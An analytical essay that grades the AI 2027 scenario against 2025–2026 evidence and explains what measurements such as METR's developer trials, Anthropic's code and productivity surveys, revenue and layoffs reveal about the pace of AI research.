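The graphing error matters because, in an average of five equally weighted categories, replacing 1.04 with 0.66 would lower the total by almost eight percentage points, the whole width of the published range. The group says its newer model would have produced a grade between those two values.

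The grade for research speedup has a different problem, because the group later lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Suppose the group had put the speedup at 1.2 in April 2025 and predicted 1.4 by December, but later decided that it had risen from 1.0 to 1.2. The speedup would have grown by 0.2, as predicted, but the grade would be zero because progress is measured from the original 1.2. That zero would be a poor measure of the pace of change, but a December scene that needed a speedup of 1.4 would still have come too early.

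The size of the largest training run may be an exception to the good results on computing power. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. In the story, by late 2025 OpenBrain is preparing its datacenters for a training run ten times larger than its latest public model's. Companies keep these figures secret, so the group is very unsure of this grade.

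The people who graded AI 2027 also wrote it, and they chose the measures, the starting values and the method of averaging. They don't seem to have inflated the grade, since they led with 65% when they could have used 75% or 84%. But during 2025 they had also come to expect slower progress, and a low grade fitted that view, so grading their own work could have biased the result in either direction.

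### Why events came on time when the numbers did not

The AI Futures Project also went through the 2025 chapters almost sentence by sentence and judged most of their claims to be on pace. The events did better than the numbers, likely for three reasons, each of which applies to different sentences.

Some sentences in AI 2027 are vague enough that many outcomes would satisfy them. In the story, coding agents make changes on their own, "sometimes saving hours or even days", and many companies find ways to use agents. A handful of good examples would confirm either claim. It also has companies updating their models "frequently". The AI Futures Project counted this as correct because companies were releasing new versions more often, several of them probably built on the same base model. One reader gave it only a B or B-minus because they had imagined a model that trained on the latest news every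 day or week. The same reader asked how the AI Futures Project could grade the leading company's lead over its rivals without saying which company was leading.

Other events were easy to foresee. By late 2025 in the story, OpenBrain has a written specification of how its model should behave. Companies already had such documents when *AI 2027* came out, and its authors admit that this was an easy prediction. The story also has companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito. OpenAI was already selling one such agent, Operator. In July 2025 it announced ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, and the agent then struggled to attract users, as the story had predicted. The forecast about users could have been wrong, since the product might have been a great success, but it covered only a few months.

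*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, concluded that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and put reality about one month behind the story. It noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. However, no model had reached the 85% on SWE-bench Verified predicted for August, even by the end of December. The story gives that figure in a note, so a review of the main text alone can miss it.

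Some events needed less progress than AI 2027 assumed. It attached its forecast of an 85% score to a sentence about coding agents that take instructions and make substantial changes to code on their own. Programmers got such agents while the best score was still around 75%. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. The agents were, if anything, slightly more reliable than AI 2027 had predicted. The event happened despite the lower score because programmers will pay for an agent that fails fairly often if checking its work takes less time than doing it themselves.

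A writer could state the lowest value at which a scene still makes sense. "Coding agents sell well once they score at least 70%" would have fit what happened in 2025, and it would have shown readers how much the scene depends on the forecast. *AI 2027* gives only the predicted value, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 75% should delay the scene or not affect it.

The clearest miss in the 2025 chapters is the size of OpenBrain's lead, one of the few claims there with a number. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. The AI Futures Project puts the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. If the story had said only that OpenBrain was "ahead", Kokotajlo and colleagues could probably have marked that sentence as correct too.

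Another sentence is hard to grade. In the story, AI models by late 2025 no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". A note in *AI 2027* excludes incidents that users deliberately provoke, but users provoked only part of Grok's behaviour. The authors left open whether the sentence was right.

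### The regrading of August 2026 and an outside tracker

The authors' forecasts moved earlier between the two gradings. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the AI Futures Project graded the story again and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, using about 75% as its working figure.

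The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show that progress sped up by that much, because the group also changed what it was measuring. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included the very poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also left out the largest Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and began to estimate the research speedup separately for public models and companies' internal ones. Removing expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but the group would have needed to grade the same predictions both times to find out whether the pace had changed.

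The worst result in August was for public salience, meaning how much AI is on people's minds. The survey the authors had chosen as their measure showed no increase. They suspect the measure was poor, because AI does seem to be a much bigger topic than it was a year earlier. This explanation is plausible, but it also favors their forecast. Authors who doubt a measure only when it disagrees with their story will give the story too high a grade.

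At 75% of the story's pace, the group expected an automated coder in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also tried 60%, which gave early 2028. Stretching the calendar like this works much better for quantities that grow steadily than for decisions. In the story, China's leadership starts to merge the country's AI companies into one project in mid-2026, about 15 months after publication. At 75% of the pace, that would happen after 20 months, in December 2026. But a government that hasn't nationalised its AI companies may never do so, and the multiplier can only delay the event.

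In the same chapter, OpenBrain reaches SL3, a security level that is supposed to stop criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The AI Futures Project thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached it by August 2026, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. The definition of SL3 is now dated because it doesn't say whether an AI agent counts as an insider. The companies might get a better grade if it covered only the theft of their models, which the plot depends on.

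An independent project, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, follows 53 predictions from the story. Its creator, who works on AI transformation in Hamburg and has no connection with the authors, presented the results on the forum LessWrong in April 2026:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

For the headline figure, the creator counts 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 61% without the nine that nobody can test yet, and to 87% without the 13 "emerging" ones as well. All three figures are correct, so someone who wants to praise or attack the story can choose the one that suits them. On the strictest reading, 14 predictions, about a quarter, had come true after a year.

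The tracker's creator sees a pattern of risks arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Most of the capabilities AI 2027 predicted came late, but several of the security and government events it predicted came early. The main early example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself. In the story, no model does comparable hacking until Agent-2 in early 2027, about a year later.

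A better explanation than "risks before capabilities" is that advanced hacking, like useful coding agents, needed less computing power and lower benchmark scores than AI 2027 assumed. Finding thousands of flaws is itself a capability, so the label doesn't fit well, and hacking is only one example. AI agents collect the tracker's evidence, and its creator approves each change by hand. The tracker is only partly independent, because the creator checks its statuses against outside references that include the AI Futures Project's own grades.

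### The story's figures for the end of 2026

*AI 2027* has a research speedup of 1.9 by the end of 2026. The November estimate by Lifland and colleagues is an overall speedup of 1.7 at Anthropic. If progress is split evenly between algorithms and computing power, that requires a research speedup of about 2.4, well above the 1.9 in *AI 2027*.

Lifland and colleagues put the 1.7 five months ahead of the story. The even split gives a lead of only a month or two, because Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress in the story's January 2027, taking the speedup past 2.4 around the turn of the year. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as it used to be. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, this range corresponds to research speedups between about 1.5 and 3.8. At the bottom of the range, Anthropic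 would be behind the story.

The estimates for earlier in the year make a single multiplier look even less suitable. Lifland and colleagues also considered an overall speedup of 1.2 for May 2026. By the same calculation, the research speedup was then about 1.4, slightly below the story's 1.5 for early 2026. The research speedup was therefore a little behind the story in May and probably ahead of it in November, which no constant pace can describe. Someone who had stretched the story's calendar by a third in August would have expected the speedup estimated for November to arrive much later than it did.

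The task-length comparisons support the opposite conclusion. In the original timelines model, a trajectory that matches the story's pace has AI completing coding tasks about three working weeks long, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. An equivalent trajectory in the newer model has AI completing tasks about a year long by then. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the story with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the task lengths from *AI 2027* are 111 times those in OpenAI's data and 114 times those in Google's.

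The original forecast concerned well-specified coding tasks like the ones METR uses in its tests, while the companies' data come from messier work, so these ratios don't show that the forecast was wrong by a factor of 100. But the scenes in *AI 2027* take place in a company, where the work is messy, so Naam's comparison is a stronger objection to the scenes than to the forecast.

If AI handles thousands of one-hour tasks that people plan and check, a lab may speed up its research a great deal even though the AI can't work alone on real projects for weeks. In AI 2027, the research speedup and the AI's time horizon on real projects rise together. A scene in which a lab gets twice as much done now looks realistic for late 2026, but one in which researchers leave an AI alone with a project for three weeks is much harder to defend.

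AI 2027's two revenue figures for the leading AI company in 2026 roughly agree. The panel beside the "Late 2026" chapter gives OpenBrain $35 billion, which is its revenue for the whole year. The authors' list of things to watch in 2026 gives the leading company $55 billion, which is its annualized revenue at the end of the year. If annualized revenue grows by a steady percentage from $18 billion to $55 billion, the company earns about $33 billion over the year, close to the panel's figure.

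The $55 billion figure was probably about right or too low. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of about $30 billion, of which around $20 billion was OpenAI's and just under $10 billion was Anthropic's. Fivefold growth in 2026, the low end of the AI Futures Project's forecast, would bring Anthropic close to $50 billion by the end of the year. Another tenfold increase, as in previous years, would bring it close to $100 billion.

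The valuation of $2.5 trillion was a much bolder prediction, because it is 45 times the $55 billion in revenue. In late 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 25 times its annualised revenue. At that ratio, a company with $55 billion in revenue would be worth $1.4 trillion, and a $2.5 trillion valuation would require $100 billion in revenue. The gap between the two ratios also explains how the story could be slightly too low on revenue in 2025 and far too high on valuation. In spring 2026 investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion, so its valuation would have had to triple in well under a year to reach the story's figure by December.

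In the story, the stock market also gains 30% in 2026. *AI 2027* doesn't name an index, so the grade could depend on whether the reader picks a technology-heavy index or one that covers the whole market. A smaller rise would be a forecast error rather than drift, because a 30% rise doesn't conflict with any of the story's other figures. Share prices depend on investors' expectations as well as companies' earnings, so revenue can triple while the market hardly moves if investors had already expected the increase. To derive a stock market boom from a takeoff model, a writer would need a rule for how far ahead investors look, and *AI 2027* doesn't have one.

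### How other forecasts did

In a survey by AI Digest, which explains AI progress to a general audience, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project analysed the results. The survey is only partly independent of *AI 2027*, since Eli Lifland co-founded AI Digest and the participants shared much of the scenario's outlook. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

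| Test | *AI 2027* | Survey's median for the end of 2025 | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 85% by mid-2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 65% by mid-2025, 80% by early 2026 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 85% by early 2026 | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.3 by early 2026 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
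| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | No prediction | 40% | 40.7% |

*AI 2027* and the survey participants were both too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* did much better on Cybench, where some survey participants had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking. Kokotajlo and colleagues also published later and had seen newer models, and a few months of extra information can matter more than a better method in a short-term forecast.

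The survey's forecasts were less accurate for events in the wider world. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap came from an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct starting point would have given only $19.2 billion.

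But participants overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* also overestimated the public's attention to AI. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how soon others will notice it. This gives writers a reason to be careful with protests and election campaigns about AI, even when the technology is on schedule.

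Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These estimates implied one or two increases, but all three ratings went up. That is weak evidence that the estimates were too low, because three related events can easily turn out the same way.

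*Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is a useful comparison because it forecast both numbers and the behavior of companies and governments. It predicted that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. *How did Leopold do?*, a review from about two years later, calls revenue his clearest miss. He had forecast an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the most generous estimate at the time of the review was $60 billion. One reader replied that missing by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, wasn't bad.

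Another reader turned the review into a running scorecard. It rates three of Aschenbrenner's predictions as on track: the growth of AI's abilities, the growth of effective compute and the amount companies would invest. Two are still open, human-level AI by 2027 and a government project to build it. The scorecard rates one as wrong, because Aschenbrenner expected downloadable models to fall behind as the leading companies kept their methods secret, but the best Chinese ones trailed by only about three to six months.

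The very best models are still proprietary, so how wrong this was depends on what "fall away" means. But the error matters for the essay's politics, because if a rival country can download something nearly as good a few months later, guarding the best model gives a government only a short lead. Aschenbrenner was right about the main trends but wrong about an event he expected to follow from them, whereas the 2025 chapters of *AI 2027* often predicted the right event with too high a number.

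## What measurements show about research speedups and layoffs

Stories about takeoff often rely on events that people in a lab would notice, such as programmers telling each other that they work twice as fast as last year, or an executive announcing that AI writes most of the company's code. Such events do happen, but researchers who measured the underlying variables usually found smaller effects, and in one case the opposite effect.

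### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers had to define each task before the flip, so they couldn't save the easy ones for AI or look productive by splitting one job into several.

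The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers therefore thought their coding uplift was 1.25 when it was about 0.84. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

The measured slowdown is now out of date. It came from a small sample using early tools, and the confidence interval for the increase in task time ran from 2% to 39%. The gap between what people believed and what happened matters more for stories, because a programmer can sincerely say that AI has made her faster when it is slowing her down.

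METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It reported in February 2026 that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people pickier.

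Holding back tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the programmer's time. But if the programmer submits only the tasks they would be willing to do by hand, and these are the ones where AI doesn't help, the measured saving will be zero.

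A writer could make a good scene out of programmers refusing to work without AI. One programmer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The scene would show that programmers depend on AI, but not how much it speeds up their coding.

### From lines of code to faster research

"AI writes 90% of our code" could be true of a company producing almost any amount of code. If people write as much code as before and AI adds nine times as much, the company produces ten times as much code. If the total hasn't changed, people write a tenth as much as they used to and may spend the time they save checking what AI wrote. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even at 90% engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has very little value.

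Anthropic has published a more useful number. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) works out what this implies for researcher uplift, meaning how many times more a researcher gets done in total. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half, the simplest formula gives

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

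The estimate of researcher uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as planning experiments. If it substitutes poorly, researchers shift most of their time to the other work and must code about 23 times faster to produce eight times the code in the time left. If it substitutes well, they spend most of their day coding and need to be only about five times faster. Uplift stays between 2.7 and 3 in both cases, so the eightfold increase is much better evidence of how much researchers get done than of how fast they code.

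But the new code may be worth less than the old. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa also adjusts for AI helping less with the most important code, and the two corrections together reduce the estimated researcher uplift to about 2. Some of the new code is also for things nobody would have bothered to build before, such as a web page that shows the dependencies between a project's tasks. According to *Anthropic Says Its Employees Use Claude for 60% of Work* (2026), an account of an earlier internal study, 27% of the work that employees did with AI wouldn't have been done without it.

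Kwa estimates that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree, and the figure would be higher if AI also helped with the rest of the job.

Researchers who get more done still need chips for their experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses this rough formula for the next step:

research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

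AI doesn't give the lab more chips, so the second factor stays at 1 and an uplift of 2.5 becomes a research speedup of about 1.7. Greenblatt also attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster research doesn't affect, so overall progress is about 1.4 times as fast.

| What increases | By how much |
|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8 times |
| What a researcher gets done | About 2.5 times |
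| Research speedup | About 1.7 times |
| Overall pace of AI progress | About 1.4 times |

The last two rows are rough. Greenblatt considers exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, which would put the overall pace between 1.2 and 1.6. Even 1.6 is far below eight, so a writer who hears about the code and has the lab make eight years of progress in one year has skipped the steps between writing more code and making faster overall progress.

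### What a fourfold gain would mean

In April 2026, Anthropic included a staff survey in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Staff estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold. Anthropic wrote that it took this figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience with the model.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what would follow if the claim in its title were literally true. Every employee would get four hours of work done in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. By Greenblatt's formula, research would be 2.15 times as fast and the overall pace 1.75 times as fast. AI would also be much further along than Greenblatt had thought, and his median estimate for the automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3.

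Greenblatt didn't believe it. He guessed that researcher uplift was 1.55, which by the same formula speeds up overall progress by only about 18%. The survey's "four times" could have meant that employees would need four times as long to do last week's tasks without AI, though without AI they would have chosen different tasks. It could also have meant that Anthropic would need four times as many people to replace the AI. That would be a smaller gain than a fourfold speedup, because four times as many people rarely get four times as much done.

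Anthropic's conclusions suggest that it didn't take the survey's fourfold uplift literally either. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require an uplift about ten times larger, or roughly 40x. Greenblatt calculates that 5.3x would be enough and understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x. The survey's figure was most likely on a looser scale than the one these models use.

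People's estimates of how much AI helps them depend heavily on how the question is worded. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made their work 3 times faster. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial in which programmers had misjudged their own speed. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

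METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May and had similar doubts about the survey in it. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the answers were little evidence about the overall level of risk. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, while the one for Mythos was a poll of 130 people on the company's chat system.

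Records of what people did with AI can overstate how much it sped up their work. METR had an AI judge estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 coding sessions from January 2026 would have taken without AI, and compared this with the time that seven of its staff spent on them. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real uplift, since people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

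A character in a story can therefore honestly claim a threefold gain while the lab's progress has barely changed. To make such claims more informative, the writer can have the same people answer the same question every few months. A rise in their answers from 2 to 4 would then suggest that something had changed, even if neither number was right.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on a lab's research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators worked inside the company between 12 August and 29 October, putting in roughly as much work as two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, describes about 15 interviews with employees and internal data on benchmark scores, computing power,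 headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

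METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

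Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and its reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish the 1.9 figure, but its conclusion depends heavily on the redacted evidence.

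The measurement also covers only well-specified tasks, and models are nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' AI research skills are also getting harder to measure as they improve.

Greenblatt's formula can be run backwards to find the researcher uplift that each estimate would require, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale:

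| Progress compared with before | Part due to AI | Research speedup | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 3.1 | 8 |

The top row is close to what Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code in the spring. The middle row needs the fourfold gain that Greenblatt had found so hard to believe in April. (The research speedup there is 2.1 instead of the 2.4 used earlier because Greenblatt credits algorithms with two thirds of progress, not half.)

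Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a much higher figure of about 10. She assumes that labour and chips matter equally for finding better algorithms, so making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. She adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic staff have informally reported a similar uplift of 12-fold, but staff have overestimated their gains before, so the agreement is weak evidence. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain.

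Another, less dramatic explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic may have benefited from training its models to reason on a large scale a year later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that speedup to AIs doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic's progress shows no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025.

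METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is partly consistent with this objection. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. The objection doesn't affect the doubling, but it means that a story could have a lab double its pace while AI does little of the research. People outside the company would find it hard to tell that AI wasn't the main cause.

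They might not notice the doubling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models rule that out. In a story set in October 2026, a journalist who knew only the public models would have good reason to write that progress was continuing as usual.

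### A threshold that a forecast can trigger

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for dramatically faster AI progress. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, so the announcement doesn't confirm METR's measurement.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic meets the rule's threshold when it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Because the rule includes expected progress, the announcement can come before the doubling.

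If a lab's progress is 1.5 times as fast as normal and the pace rises by 10% each quarter, it will reach twice the normal pace in about nine months. A company that looks nine months ahead can announce today that it has met the threshold, while one that waits for the measurement will announce it next year. The same announcement would then mean a pace of 1.5 times normal at the first company and 2 times normal at the second.

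The months before the announcement show how little the wording revealed about the pace:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told the public |
|---|---|
| August | AI is speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It has failed to notice one in time before, and may "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
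| 10 November | It has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the August report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" didn't show how close the estimate was, since it would also have been true at 1.1. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the speedup might plausibly have passed 2 already. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July might already have crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

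The announcements of 9 and 10 November are consistent, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. An editor might still object to a novel that put them on consecutive days.

Including forecasts makes sense for a safety rule, because a benchmark score can show that research has sped up only after the research has produced a model, when it may be too late for precautions. But including forecasts also makes the event a poor gauge of how fast research is moving now. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. The announcement also appeared in an amended prospectus, where companies have a strong legal reason to disclose risks early. In a story, the threshold scene mainly shows what the company's leaders believe is coming.

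### What a layoff shows about automation

Layoffs are an even weaker sign of the fraction of tasks automated, because a company that blames AI for job cuts usually has no comparison group to test that explanation against.

Programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI saved them 20% of their time, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. A company with 100 programmers who believed the same might dismiss 20 and expect the other 80 to do all the work. If AI slowed them as much as it did in the trial, the 80 would get as much done as 67 did before. AI would have caused the layoff despite a coding uplift below 1, and managers would discover the lost output months later, when deadlines slipped.

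A company can also cut jobs to pay for AI. If it dismisses 100 people who cost $200,000 a year each, it has another $20 million a year to spend on computing power. It could truthfully say that AI caused the layoffs even if AI hadn't taken over any tasks.

Large gains from AI needn't cause layoffs either. Of all companies, Anthropic has the best evidence of a large uplift, yet Cotra's calculation assumes that its human workforce is still growing about as fast as before. A lab racing its competitors has good reason to hire more researchers when each one gets more done. A company that wants to shrink can often do so quietly by not replacing people who leave.

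National productivity figures can't show whether a company's explanation for a layoff is right. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did 1.4% of all work in the United States in mid-2026. Even if AI had already made that work 2.2 times as productive, as in their extreme scenario for 2030, their formula gives a total gain of 0.6 × 0.014 × 0.8, or about 0.7%. Ordinary swings in the economy could easily hide a gain that small, spread over several years. So AI could have replaced most of the people in one call centre even if national productivity is weak. Strong productivity wouldn't confirm that AI caused a particular layoff either, since it could have other causes.

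Employment in exposed occupations, those whose tasks AI can do, is more informative. Suppose the number of programmers falls by 6% in a year when other office jobs fall by 2%. Comparing the two removes the effect of anything that hit all office jobs, such as a recession, and leaves a gap of four percentage points. AI may explain the gap, but so may higher interest rates, if software companies depend more on borrowed money, or a correction after years of overhiring. Comparing junior and senior programmers within the same companies rules out some of these explanations, but not the possibility that companies short of money stop hiring beginners first.

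Showing that AI causes job losses would require a randomized experiment like METR's, but on jobs instead of tasks. A large employer could give AI to half its offices, chosen by lottery, a year before the others, and then compare hiring. That would measure the effect on the offices fairly well, but it would miss jobs lost at rival companies if the offices with AI took their customers, as in the firm of 100. Even a very good study could therefore get the total for the economy wrong.

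In a story, the reason a company gives for a layoff works best as a way to show readers something about the company, such as that its managers expect AI to do the work, or that blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales. If the plot needs the automation to be real, the writer should also show the work getting done after the layoff.

### Which events track their variable

An event tracks a variable closely if it would be hard to bring about at a very different value. Several events that stories like to use fail this test:

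| Event | Variable it seems to show | Values that fit the event |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers say AI makes them 25% faster | Coding uplift | 0.84 in METR's first trial, and probably well above 1 today |
| AI writes 90% of the code | Research speedup | From about 1 to well above 2 |
| Each person merges eight times as much code | Researcher uplift | About 2 to 3, if AI helps only with coding |
| A lab's models improve twice as fast on an unchanged index | Overall pace | About 2 on the tasks in the index, whatever the cause |
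| A lab announces that it has met a threshold for doubled progress | Overall pace | Any value from which the lab expects to reach 2 |
| A company blames AI for layoffs | Fraction of tasks automated | Almost any value, including zero |

Revenue is hard to fake because customers have to pay. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses it for that reason, and finds that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Combined growth could speed up like this even if no company's growth did, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If OpenAI starts with $20 billion and grows 3.5-fold each year while Anthropic starts with $10 billion and grows tenfold, their total grows 5.7-fold in the first year and 7.3-fold in the second, because Anthropic makes up more of it.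 A writer who wants revenue to signal acceleration should follow one company.

An outage can show more about AI's research uplift than an announcement can. If a lab's AI systems fail for a week and its researchers get half as much done as usual, the uplift was about 2. If they hardly fall behind, it was close to 1. The researchers should drop dashboards and other extras and do only the most important work, because otherwise the slowdown will overstate how much AI had been adding. They also need to remember how to work without AI, which many of METR's programmers no longer wanted to do by late 2025.

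## Surveys that ask people to turn described events into numbers

A scenario writer starts with a number and invents events to fit it. Researchers can do the reverse by describing events to people and asking what growth or employment they would expect to follow. The range of answers shows how closely numbers and events are connected. If experts who read the same description expect anything from 1% to 7% growth a year, a writer could honestly attach any of those figures to the same scenes.

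### Three descriptions of AI in 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked people to turn described events into numbers for the American economy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026 in collaboration with economists from several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with exceptional records in forecasting contests, and 401 members of the public. They took eight hours on average to complete it.

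Everyone surveyed read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, adds some of the details about business.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
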